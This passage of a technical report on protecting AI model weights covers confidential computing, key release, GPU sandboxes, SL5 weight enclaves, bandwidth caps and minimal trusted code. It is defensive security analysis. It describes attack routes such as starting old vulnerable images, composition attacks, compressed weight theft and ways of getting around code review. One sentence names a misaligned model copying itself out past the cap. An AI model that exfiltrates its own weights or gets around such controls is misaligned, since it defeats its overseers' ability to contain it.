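| Step | Code and hardware that must be right | What a compromised orchestrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Build the image | Compiler, image builder, outside libraries, the builders' workstations | Nothing, if the build machines are separate from the cluster |
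| Encrypt the weights | The machine that holds the plaintext weights after training | Nothing, if that machine is separate too |
| Place the job | None | Refuse or delay it, or start the wrong image |
| Attest | Processor, GPU, their firmware and the code that measures the software | Drop or repeat reports |
| Release the key | Report checker, approved list, key storage, the accounts that can edit the list | Ask for keys |
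| Decrypt and run | Decryption code, guest kernel, GPU driver, CUDA, serving engine, GPU firmware | Send malformed files, messages and requests |

The scheduler and container runtime are no longer part of the trusted code, but they still choose which image starts. An attacker who controls them can start an old image with a known flaw, exploit the flaw and use the image's access to the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". The company prevents it by removing each retired image from the approved list, which requires a person to decide promptly every time someone finds a flaw.

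The orchestrator may also pass settings to the job, such as which files to open and how much to log. If the hashes don't cover these settings, a hostile scheduler could turn on debugging output without changing the image. The image must therefore either have fixed settings or check them against a signed list. As in Apple's system, monitoring tools should get only predefined measurements. Agent tools should run on other machines and exchange only text with the serving engine, though text from a compromised tool can still attack the engine, just as a customer's request can.

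*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE for this kind of rule. The standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it doesn't test the hardware that the method depends on.

### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. A cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use, but an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching a GPU server. Running the service on the company's own machine removes that danger, but the company then has to write its own report checker, which is easy to get wrong, and protect the connection to it.

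The remaining option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the key never exists outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this. Such a service is awkward to build because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage. On those machines, the service has to stay running and hold the key in encrypted memory, and the company could lose the key if every copy stopped.

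For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load weights, and logging every key release. This fits poorly with the daily restarts from a clean image described earlier, because a cluster of 1,000 servers would need 1,000 key releases a day. The service would rarely be offline, and a single illicit request would be harder to spot.

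The encrypted weights also need protection. An attacker who controls the storage system can copy them and wait for a flaw in the key service, a leaked key or a break in the encryption. An attacker who already has the copy needs to steal only a 32-byte key rather than a terabyte of weights.

### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the dangers into systemic risks, which come with the confidential computing components, and introduced risks, which a company adds through its own design, code or settings.

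| | Systemic | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Someone steals a hardware maker's signing key | The key service approves an outdated image |
| Isolation | A flaw in the processor or hypervisor exposes protected memory | Staff leave debug mode available |
| GPU | A flaw in the GPU's firmware exposes its memory | The image fails to switch on the GPU's protections |
| Supply of software and hardware | An attacker plants a flaw at the vendor | An attacker takes over the company's build server |
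| Main remedy | Fast patching and a team that searches for zero-days | Simpler design, audits and attack exercises |

There are 13 kinds of introduced risk and four kinds of systemic risk. A company can remove many of the introduced risks without a vendor's help. A state's zero-days mostly matter for the systemic risks, and against those the company can only patch flaws that others have found or look for flaws itself.

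The line between the two is less clear than the table suggests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count flaws in Linux, Docker and PyTorch as introduced when the company installs that software inside the protected environment. The company didn't write that code but chose to include it, so the size of the image is a design decision. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base and adding only the libraries the program needs.

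They also want every party to be able to check that the finished image matches its source code, ideally through a reproducible build like Tinfoil's. If two parties build the image separately, an attacker has to compromise both, or the source and tools they share.

Their paper is a design guide, and they say it isn't a full security review. It covers inference on a single accelerator and leaves out training and the links between GPUs. It doesn't measure how often a system built this way would resist an attack.

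### Sandboxes for code that needs a GPU

Some code on a cluster, such as an experiment that an AI agent has just written, needs a GPU but no access to valuable weights. If it shares a server with a job that holds weights, a sandbox has to contain it. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the GPU driver they expose.

In a plain container, the program calls NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel directly. A flaw in any call it can make may give it control of the host and of every other container there. (The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws described earlier offered a way out even before the driver came into play.)

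gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel written in Go, a memory-safe language, between the container and Linux. It handles most system calls itself. For GPU work, it compares each driver call with a list of known calls and forwards the matches to the host's driver. It supports only certain driver versions, because NVIDIA changes the format of the calls. Once a program has set up its queues, it can also send work straight to the GPU without a call for gVisor to check.

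The filter shrinks the attack surface but leaves the driver in the host's trusted code. If it blocked access to four-fifths of the 935,000 lines in NVIDIA's open driver, the remaining 187,000 would still have only a 15 per cent chance of containing no exploitable vulnerabilities at the illustrative density.

When the host assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the GPU's driver runs in the guest's kernel instead of on the host.

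| Sandbox | Where the driver runs | What the sandboxed code can reach | What a driver flaw gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Host kernel | Every call the driver offers to programs | The host and all its containers |
| gVisor | Host kernel | Listed calls, and GPU queues directly | The same, if a listed call reaches the flaw |
| Virtual machine with a GPU | Guest kernel | The guest's whole driver and, after taking over the guest, the GPU's registers and firmware | Only that virtual machine |

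To get from the virtual machine to the host, the attacker needs another flaw, in the hypervisor, the IOMMU's configuration or the GPU itself. If the company later gives the GPU to another job, altered firmware settings or leftover data could survive an incomplete reset and put that job at risk. The company can avoid this by never moving a GPU from untrusted experiments to jobs with valuable weights.

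These sandboxes don't protect the weights inside them. They suit experiments on small models, but the serving engine for a valuable model needs hardware to protect it from the host.

### Rules for weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1) describes a network with no outside connections that contains smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves. Training, inference, fine-tuning and any other work that needs direct access to the weights happens in these enclaves, each of which sits in a single building. Software that doesn't need the weights, including orchestration code, can run outside the enclaves and send approved jobs in.

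The rules extend NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and keep its numbering. Under CM-7(5), an enclave can run only programs on an approved list, each of which must first pass testing and be cryptographically signed. A compromised scheduler could then start only programs that the company has already approved.

Neither a signed image nor a list of approved programs stops an attacker who takes over a running program. If the list includes Python, it must also cover each script, because Python will otherwise run any file it receives.

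Under SI-7(15), the accelerator must also check the signatures of all code it runs, down to the individual GPU programs that make up a model's computation. Serving engines that compile GPU programs at runtime would have to compile them beforehand and have them signed. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to enforce code verification and memory isolation, but they warn that today's accelerators don't fully meet their requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, both depend on the processor's protected virtual machine.

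Signatures also cover only what each program does, not the order in which programs run or the data they receive. A model's computation includes harmless operations that copy memory and others that prepare results to leave the GPU. A hostile host that chooses the order and memory addresses of these operations might combine them to move weights into the results, even though every operation has a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

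Reviewing every combination isn't practical, because 50 approved operations can form about 10<sup>17</sup> sequences of ten. Thiergart and colleagues suggest letting the accelerator's firmware accept only an approved sequence, as Ascend-CC does, or fusing the operations into a few large programs that engineers have checked both singly and together. Fusing leaves the host fewer pieces to rearrange and needs no help from the chip maker, but it takes more work from the company. They leave open whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings.

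### A cap on outgoing data

SC-7(10) is meant for cases where all these protections fail. It calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a limit. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 11.6 days.

A simple limiter keeps an allowance that grows by *R* bytes every second, up to a maximum of *B*. A packet may leave only if the allowance covers its size, which the limiter then subtracts. In any period of *t* seconds, the total that leaves is therefore at most

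*B* + *R* × *t*.

The limiter only needs to count bytes, not interpret them, detect an attacker or keep a secret, so a few hundred lines of logic could be enough. At the illustrative density, 500 lines would have a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw, and a program that small is also a good candidate for a formal proof. The limit holds even if an attacker controls the guest kernel, the GPU driver and the serving engine behind it. It would also apply to a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out, a threat that Thiergart and colleagues plan to address more directly in later drafts.

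The limiter protects the weights only if every outgoing cable passes through it and nobody can change its settings from inside the enclave or over the network. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, so the weights could also leak through the people and procedures that handle the media.

Attackers can also shrink what they steal. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can tolerate slow and costly decompression. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, around 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test dropped by only 1.6 per cent. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, based only on how closely the compressed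 weights matched the originals.

In their model, the chance of a successful theft is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. The table applies this formula to a one-terabyte model, assuming a 5 per cent daily chance of detection. The last two columns show the cap that would make the theft take a year, and how much ordinary text that cap would allow at four bytes per token.

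| Compression | Time at 1 MB/s | Chance of escaping detection | Cap for a one-year theft | Text that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 days | 55% | 32 KB/s | 7,900 tokens/s |
| 16-fold | 17 hours | 96% | 2 KB/s | 500 tokens/s |
| 100-fold | 2.8 hours | 99% | 0.3 KB/s | 80 tokens/s |

The middle row may be too pessimistic for a company that already stores its weights in a compact format, because a thief would not get the full 16-fold saving. Even so, one megabyte per second is too high a rate to allow for a one-terabyte model unless detection is very good. Splitting the theft across several enclaves running the same model shortens it further, as splitting it across servers did on the partitioned host.

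### When the cap can't be low enough

Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. Their own network meets this condition more easily because it serves internal users and has no public connections.

A cap on outgoing data may not protect the weights of a public chat service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or about 27 kilobytes. One million such users would receive 27 gigabytes a day. A cap high enough to serve them would let an attacker send out a one-terabyte model in about 37 days, or in a little over two days after 16-fold compression. Images, audio and video would require a much higher cap.

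A company can lower the cap by shrinking its legitimate output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before they leave. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how far answers can shrink when the receiver has a smaller model to help decode them. Earlier researchers had used language models to compress ordinary text losslessly to about a tenth of its size. Rinberg and colleagues got answers down to about 3 per cent by asking the model for a shorter version before compressing it. At that ratio, the 27 gigabytes a day would fall to about 0.8, and under a matching cap, copying out an uncompressed one-terabyte model would take over three years.

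Their most extreme method sends ten bits per problem. A small model outside the boundary works on the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions, which a large model inside answers. This fixed 23 to 72 per cent of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones, counting only problems that a larger model solved. But much of the gain came from the extra thinking. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, the small model did slightly better answering its own questions, fixing 10.8 per cent of its mistakes against 6.9 per cent with the large model's answers. The method can't yet replace the large model's full answers. Ordinary compression could be used sooner because it keeps the whole answer.

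The bandwidth cap doesn't protect decryption keys, which are small enough to leak even through the slow timing channels described earlier. If a copy of the encrypted weights is stored outside the enclave, an attacker who extracts the key doesn't need to move the weights past the cap. Attested key release and the cap therefore complement each other only if the company keeps the encrypted weights inside the enclave or binds the key to hardware that won't reveal it. Thiergart and colleagues call for a dedicated key store on each accelerator that the host can't read. The code and ideas behind a model are also small enough to leak quickly despite the cap, so they need separate protection.

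### What researchers give up

Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves. Researchers often work in notebooks, where they run a few lines, look at the result and then change the next lines. If testing and signing took half a day per change, 30 small changes that a researcher could try in an hour would take 15 working days. The ban most affects fine-tuning, debugging large training runs and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because all three need the weights.

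The bandwidth cap also limits interpretability research and training. Suppose a researcher wants to save the internal values that a model computes for a 1,000-token prompt, with 100 layers of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each. That is two gigabytes, which takes 33 minutes to transfer at one megabyte per second and over 11 days at two kilobytes per second. The researcher instead has to write the analysis in advance, get it signed, run it inside and take out only a summary. Training a model across several sites would be harder still. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying training updates between buildings on physical media once a day, but call the idea speculative.

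They leave the wider SL5 network less restricted. AI agents can write and run experiments there in confined machines without the full human review that enclave code needs, but they have no direct access to the weights. Like the separate image for experiments suggested earlier, this works for small models but not for studying behavior that appears only at full scale.

Researchers under pressure may also get around code review. An engineer could get one flexible tool signed, and if it read its instructions from a settings file, colleagues could use it to run almost anything without another review. Reviewers would have to reject such tools or review each settings file as they would code.

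There is no public measurement of how much these measures slow research. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a prototype SL5 data center and tests of researchers' productivity behind an air gap among the task force's plans. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets the goal that American AI companies should be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. They would need to rehearse these workflows beforehand. They may also be far from SL5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

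Running a trained model is easier to fit within such rules. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models. They would have strict partitions, formally verified protocols between the partitions, and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says companies could build these facilities now with proven technology, but it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their fixed software and limited connections restrict general use.

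## How small can a serving or training stack be in principle?

An inference-only data center can leave out most of what an ordinary server runs, but it still needs code that loads the weights, drives the GPUs and turns requests into answers. The arithmetic of a language model takes very little code. Most of the stack chooses, compiles and schedules that arithmetic and delivers it to a GPU.

### How much code the arithmetic needs

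Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers with the same structure but different weights. In each layer, the program multiplies the numbers by weight matrices to get three new matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and computes

softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*) × *V*.

Here *d* is the length of each row of *K*, and softmax turns a row of scores into proportions that add up to one. This step lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes each token. The model then does a few more matrix multiplications and applies a simple function to each number between multiplications. After the last layer, one more multiplication produces a score for every possible next token.

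Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, fitted all of this into about 3,000 bytes of C that can run OpenAI's GPT-2. By his count, basic matrix arithmetic takes 700 bytes and the transformer itself 600. He squeezed the source as far as he could, so readable code would be longer. Two projects by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, *llama2.c* and *llm.c*, give a better idea of its length.

| Program | Job | Size | What the count leaves out |
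|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's program | Runs GPT-2 on a CPU | About 3,000 bytes | Operating system, C library, compiler |
| llama2.c | Runs small Llama 2 models on a CPU | About 973 lines | The same, and the PyTorch code that trains and converts the model |
| llm.c, CPU version | Trains GPT-2 on a CPU | About 1,000 lines | Operating system, C library, compiler |
| llm.c, GPU version | Trains GPT-2 on a GPU | About 2,000 lines at first, later about 3,000 | Operating system, CUDA and its libraries, GPU driver, GPU firmware |

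Karpathy describes llama2.c as a 700-line file, though it has since grown longer. The first GPU version of llm.c roughly matched the speed of PyTorch in a plain configuration. It had grown to about 3,000 lines by the time it slightly beat PyTorch with shorter number formats and a faster attention routine. llm.c doesn't need PyTorch (245 MB) or Python (107 MB), but it still depends on CUDA, the driver and the firmware.

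Other small projects replace different layers of the stack. The open-source engine nano-vLLM reproduces the core of vLLM, including request batching, in a small amount of Python, but it runs on PyTorch and CUDA. Tinygrad, a small machine learning framework, has its own code for launching GPU programs on some AMD and NVIDIA chips. It can work without CUDA's user-mode driver but still needs the GPU's firmware.

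Serving the model on CPUs alone, as the CPU programs do, would be a drastic way to remove the whole GPU stack, but it would be slow. If a model uses all its weights for every token, a server that reads memory at 500 gigabytes a second needs four seconds per token for two terabytes of weights. A model that uses only a tenth of its weights for each token would need 0.4 seconds. That might be fast enough for a few very sensitive tasks, but not for a service with many users.

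### Recording the driver's work

A GPU stack is large partly because it was built for games, whose GPU work changes unpredictably from moment to moment. A neural network usually runs the same GPU jobs in the same order, and only the data changes. *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021) therefore runs the full stack once, records what it does to the GPU, and later repeats the recording with a much smaller program.

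The recorder sits in the GPU driver, where all traffic between processor and GPU has to pass through registers, shared memory and interrupts. It adds about 700 lines to the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs and about 1,000 to the one for Broadcom's v3d. Just before each job starts, the recorder copies the memory that holds the GPU's commands and programs, without having to interpret them. To find where the model's input and output lie in that memory, the developer feeds in random data and searches the copies for the same bytes.

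The replayer allocates memory, rebuilds the GPU's page tables and restores the copies. It then loads the new input, repeats the recorded register writes, waits for the interrupts and reads out the answer. Park and Lin call a replay correct if the GPU goes through the same sequence of states as it did during recording. The replayer can't read those states directly, so it compares the events that reveal a change, such as an interrupt or a register that returns a new value, with the recording. If one differs, it resets the GPU and starts again.

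| GPU | Original stack | Replayer |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Mali | Framework of 500,000 lines, closed runtime of 48 MB, driver of 45,000 lines | 2,800 lines in ordinary Linux, or 1,000 in TrustZone, the protected mode of Arm processors |
| Broadcom v3d | Framework of 223,000 lines, runtime of 7 MB, driver of 3,000 lines | 1,000 lines inside the Linux kernel, or 4,000 lines with no operating system |

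These counts also have omissions. The 1,000 lines in TrustZone run on a protected kernel of about 300,000 lines. The count for the version without an operating system is more complete, at about 50 KB of machine code for everything except the recordings. The hardest part of building that version was switching on the GPU's power and clocks, which is poorly documented, so Park and Lin copied the register writes Linux makes.

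The smaller stack took on average 20 per cent less time than the original to run a network on the Mali GPU and 5 per cent more on v3d, and it always started faster. Park and Lin replayed six networks on Mali 2,000 times each, with random inputs and other programs competing for memory, and every result matched a reference computed on the CPU.

The replayer also checks each recording before running it. It rejects access to registers that don't belong to the GPU, and it sets up the page tables itself so that the GPU can't reach other memory. But it can't determine what the recorded GPU programs compute. Park and Lin argue that a forged recording could at worst hang the GPU, which is true of the attacks they consider. On a server that must keep its weights secret, a forged recording could also copy the weights into the answer.

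The full stack therefore remains trusted at recording time. The gain is still large, because the recording machine can sit in a separate room with no customers and no outside connection. It doesn't need the real weights either, because Park and Lin let developers choose for each input whether to store its values or only its address. A company could record with random weights and supply the real ones during replay. A state would then have to compromise the recording machine in advance and plant a GPU program that reviewers fail to notice.

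*Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (2021) moves the GPU stack to a cloud virtual machine during recording, while the GPU in the user's own device runs the computation. The protected side of the device then needs only a replayer of about 30 KB.

### Would replay work on a data center GPU?

Park and Lin tested only GPUs that share a chip with the processor. They argue that the idea extends to separate GPU cards, but expect more complicated traffic, more variation between runs and larger memory copies. On NVIDIA's protected GPUs, the driver and firmware also encrypt their messages with keys that change at each start, so recorded messages would not work after a restart. The replayer would have to store the messages unencrypted and encrypt them with the current keys, which would require it to implement part of NVIDIA's protocol.

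By default, a recording also works only on the GPU model and firmware version that produced it. Park and Lin moved recordings from two smaller Mali GPUs to a larger one by patching a few registers and the page table format. Moving recordings from the larger GPU to the smaller ones would have required knowledge that only Arm has. This limit would matter less for a cluster with thousands of identical GPUs than for phones, but every firmware update would require new recordings.

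A recording can be replayed on new data, but its sequence of jobs and the size of each buffer are fixed. Prompts vary in length, so a language model server would need several recordings. With eight prompt-length brackets, whose upper limits double from 256 to 32,768 tokens, and six batch sizes, it would need 48. The server would pad each prompt to the top of its bracket. If prompt lengths are spread evenly within a bracket, a quarter of the positions would be padding.

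The replayer also runs one job at a time, to keep the order of events predictable. On Mali this added only 4 per cent on average, because the jobs were long. A model that launches 1,000 GPU programs per token and loses 10 microseconds after each would lose 10 milliseconds per token. Packing 100 programs into each job would cut that to 0.1 milliseconds. It would also give a hostile host fewer pieces to rearrange in the composition attacks described earlier.

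### VECODI's 1,523 lines

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, cut trusted code by 96 per cent on a single-core microcontroller whose processor divides memory into a Secure World and a Normal World. The usual way to protect a model on such a chip is to put the whole inference program in the Secure World, next to the device's keys. Kiri and colleagues measured that version at 34,865 lines, mostly a library of neural network routines.

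In this design, the inference program stays in normal memory. While it is idle, a small piece of code in the Secure World marks the program and its decrypted weights as secure, so other software can't read them. To run the model, that code switches off interrupts, opens the memory, starts the inference program and closes the memory again when it finishes. Nothing else can run while the memory is open, because the chip has only one core. This takes 1,523 lines of code in the Secure World and adds 0.83 milliseconds to an inference that takes 1,161 milliseconds.

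The smaller number, 1,523 lines, counts only the code an attacker must break to reach the Secure World. An attacker could instead get the weights through the inference program, which handles them decrypted, and Kiri and colleagues state that the model's owner must make sure it doesn't leak them. By this report's definition, the trusted code for the weights is therefore the inference program plus the 1,523 lines, or about 36,000 lines. At the illustrative flaw density used earlier, that code has a 70 per cent chance of containing no usable flaw, compared with 98.5 per cent for the 1,523 lines alone. Both counts also appear to leave out Trusted Firmware-M, the existing Secure World software on which Kiri and colleagues built.

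Little of the mechanism carries over to a cluster. A GPU server has dozens of processor cores, eight GPUs and several network cards, all working at once, and it can't stop everything else for a second while one request runs. The test model is only 76 KB, and only its last three layers were encrypted, though the design allows encrypting all of it. A company guarding a frontier model would want to keep every layer secret.

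The Secure World code runs the model only for requests with a valid signature. It counts these requests and stops at a limit set by the model's owner, which Kiri and colleagues use to slow thieves who try to rebuild a model from its answers. The guard on a GPU server could keep such a counter for each customer with very little code.

### A minimum for serving a frozen model

The table estimates the trusted code for a server that runs one fixed model as part of a cluster. It assumes the partitioned design described earlier, with a replayer instead of NVIDIA's driver and CUDA. The code that converts text to tokens runs outside the boundary and never has access to the weights.

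| Layer | Lines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernel, proved C code | 10,000 | Measured on seL4 |
| Isolation kernel, unproved assembly and boot code | 1,500 | Measured on seL4 for Arm |
| Machine startup and IOMMU setup | 5,000 | Guess |
| Loader, with attestation, key request, signature check and decryption | 5,000 | Guess |
| Outside network driver and protocols | 0 | Kept in a partition without weights |
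| Guard | 1,000 | Guess |
| Batching and choice of the next token | 2,000 | Guess; llama2.c has 973 lines in total |
| GPU control by replay | 10,000 | Guess; 2,800 measured on a Mali GPU |
| Traffic between GPUs | 3,000 | Guess |
| GPU programs | 5,000 | Guess; llm.c has 2,000 to 3,000 lines, but calls NVIDIA's libraries |
| **Total without firmware** | **42,500** | |
| GPU firmware | About 500,000 | Rough guess from the size of the file |
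| Firmware of the processor, mainboard and network card | Unknown | Closed and different on each machine |

Excluding the proved kernel code, 32,500 lines remain. At the illustrative density, the chance that they contain no usable flaw is 72 per cent. If every guess is three times too low, the chance drops to 39 per cent. The guesses could easily be off by that much, because production code must handle hardware faults and odd cases that a demonstration can ignore. Proving all 32,500 lines correct would take about 42 person-years at the rate of seL4's first proof.

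The estimate in the kernel row is also optimistic, since seL4's proofs don't yet cover a single kernel running on several cores, and its security theorems don't apply to x86 processors. For comparison, the smallest guest system that NVIDIA describes for confidential GPU machines has a stripped root file system but still contains a Linux kernel and the full driver, or about two million lines of code.

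The firmware estimate comes from the 2022 file, which contained about 10 MB of machine code. At an assumed 20 bytes per source line, that is about 500,000 lines, more than ten times the total for everything above it in the table. Code of that size would have more than a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one usable flaw.

Replay makes that firmware much harder to attack without making it smaller. An ordinary driver sends the firmware requests that depend on what programs ask for, while a replayer sends the same recorded requests every time. A customer's prompt can therefore change the numbers the GPU multiplies but not the commands the firmware reads. An attacker who takes over the replayer could send other commands, but would by then already have the weights. The main remaining dangers are a firmware flaw that the host or a faulty device can reach, and a backdoor planted before NVIDIA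 signed the firmware.

### Can the compiler be left out?

The table counts no compiler, although compilers produce all the machine code in it. A company has three ways to avoid trusting one.

One way to remove the compiler from the trusted code is to prove that the compiled program does the same as its source, as the seL4 developers have done for their kernel on some processors. This gives the strongest assurance, but the proof tools need a formal model of both the source language and the machine's instructions. NVIDIA doesn't publish full descriptions of its GPUs' instructions, so proving this for a GPU program would first require reverse engineering.

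Another approach is to check the machine code for a single property, as Honeycomb does for memory writes. But a program that copies weights into the answer buffer would pass Honeycomb's check.

The third way is to check the result instead of the program. Suppose a layer computes *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is a fixed matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 whole numbers, and all arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p*. Before the server takes any requests, trusted code picks a secret random row of numbers *s* and stores *u* = *sW*. For each request, it then tests whether

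*u* · *x* = *s* · *y*.

If *y* is right, the two sides always agree, because *s* · *y* = *sWx* = *u* · *x*. If *y* is wrong in any position, they agree with probability 1/*p*, which is about one in four billion for a 32-bit prime. The test needs 20,000 multiplications, whereas computing *y* needs 100 million. It suits a frozen model well because the server computes *u* only once. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced tests of this type in the 1970s.

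The test helps keep weights secret as well as catch errors, because a GPU program that returned weights instead of the correct result would fail it. But language models normally use rounded fractions, not whole numbers, so the test has to tolerate small differences, and a malicious program could hide weights in the last digits. The test also covers only matrix multiplication, a restriction Park and Lin point out in Slalom, an earlier system for handing neural network arithmetic to an untrusted GPU. Intermediate results would have to travel from the GPU to the processor after every layer, which would slow a large model considerably.

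For a frozen model, recording and review may be more practical than any of these. Engineers compile the GPU programs once, record them, compare their results with those of a simple program such as llama2.c on many inputs, and sign the recording. The comparison would catch ordinary compiler bugs, but not a backdoor that acts only on a secret phrase. Researchers are still studying how much formal methods can do for AI infrastructure as a whole. Society Speaks' discussion page *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a RAND study of the question.

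### Why training needs more code

Recording also works for training, at least on a small scale. Park and Lin recorded one training step of a network that reads handwritten digits. Each step ran the same 72 GPU jobs. The replayer repeated the recorded step, and ordinary CPU code decided after each repetition whether to stop. Over 20 steps, the replay took 40 per cent less time than the original stack.

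Unlike work on a single small chip, a large training run sends traffic between GPUs, and this traffic can include the weights. When a cluster only answers requests, its GPUs exchange intermediate results and the weights stay where the loader put them. In one common way of training large models, each GPU stores only a slice of every layer and collects the other slices from other GPUs just before it needs them, so plaintext weights cross the network at every step. The code that moves them, and any network card or switch on the way, must then be trusted unless the GPUs encrypt the links.

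Hardware failures add more. If a GPU fails on average once in 50,000 hours, a run on 10,000 GPUs loses one every five hours. The software therefore has to save checkpoints, and a standard approximation for the best interval between them is

√(2 × time to write a checkpoint × average time between failures).

If writing takes five minutes, this gives a checkpoint about every 55 minutes, or 26 a day. A model with a trillion parameters has about two terabytes of weights at two bytes each. Adam, the usual training method, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, which adds about eight terabytes at four bytes each. The cluster would write 10 terabytes in five minutes, or 33 gigabytes a second, and send out 260 terabytes a day. All of it has to be encrypted before it leaves the trusted partition, and a restart has to fetch the keys and decrypt a checkpoint. A serving machine, by contrast,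 only receives weights.

A restart may also leave the run with fewer GPUs or a different layout. A recording made for the old layout won't work on the new one, so the company needs recordings for several layouts or enough spare machines to restore the original. If all these additions doubled the unproved code to 65,000 lines, the chance that it contains no usable flaw would fall from 72 to 52 per cent.

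That figure applies to a training program that stays the same, but researchers change theirs every day to try a different layer, a new learning rate schedule or another way of mixing data. If they add 1,000 lines a day that touch the weights, that makes 250,000 in a working year. At the average flaw rate, the chance that none of those lines contains a usable flaw is 8 per cent, and new code probably has more flaws than average. Each change to the model's structure would also require a new recording, which someone would have to check.

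A company could shrink its trusted code by having researchers describe training runs in files instead of writing programs. Each file would list layers, sizes and training settings, and a small fixed program would assemble the run from approved GPU programs. This would cover many experiments, such as those that change only the size of the model or the data, but not research that needs a new operation. Reviewers would still have to look for harmful combinations.

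Training has one advantage over serving, because outsiders can't send requests to a training cluster. Its main inputs are data files, which a separate machine can convert to lists of token numbers beforehand. A loader that accepts only whole numbers within a fixed range takes very little code and gives an attacker little to exploit. The larger danger comes from the people who write the training code and the outside packages they bring in.

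### Chips with fixed schedules

Firmware is by far the largest entry in the estimate for serving. Software above it can't make it smaller, but a chip designed for the purpose could need less of it. A GPU needs schedulers, page tables and firmware because many things are settled while it runs, such as which program goes to which core and which data stays in its caches. On a chip with a fixed schedule, the compiler sets in advance what each unit does in every clock cycle. Groq has built inference chips along these lines. The firmware on such a chip has little to do beyond loading the schedule, starting it and reporting faults.

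A complete schedule is also easier to check than a GPU program, because it contains no choices that depend on the data. A checking program can trace every value that reaches an outgoing connection back through the schedule to confirm that it came from the final scoring step. The compiler could then be left out of the trusted code, provided the checker and the chip are correct.

Google has tried designing a small system from the chip up. *CantripOS*, a 2023 slide deck by Tate-Gans, Leffler and Yick, presents an operating system for a low-power chip with a machine learning accelerator. The system combines the seL4 kernel with system services written entirely in Rust. One service loads the model, starts the accelerator, handles its interrupts and returns the results. Applications can only ask that service to run a model once or at intervals, cancel it, check or wait for it, and fetch its output.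 A separate security processor checks the software at startup.

The engineers meant the whole system to fit in four megabytes of memory and hoped for two. One of its largest parts was a 130 KB debugging console, which a production version could drop. The team had also changed the seL4 kernel to reclaim memory after startup, and its slides list the modified kernel as not yet verified. Engineers who choose a verified kernel may therefore lose its proof when they adapt it to their hardware.

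RAND proposes an approach of this kind, which it calls "concept-to-circuit", for its inference data centers. Designers would start from the few functions the facility needs, build only those, and use formal methods on the parts that must not fail. RAND recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping now.

Using a new chip means trusting its designers, their software tools and the factory, and a state could try to tamper with any of them. A chip also takes years to develop, and AI companies change the structure of their models more often than that, so a chip that could run only one model would probably be out of date by the time it was ready. Designers would have to support a range of layer types and sizes, and each addition would restore some of the flexibility that makes GPUs hard to trust.
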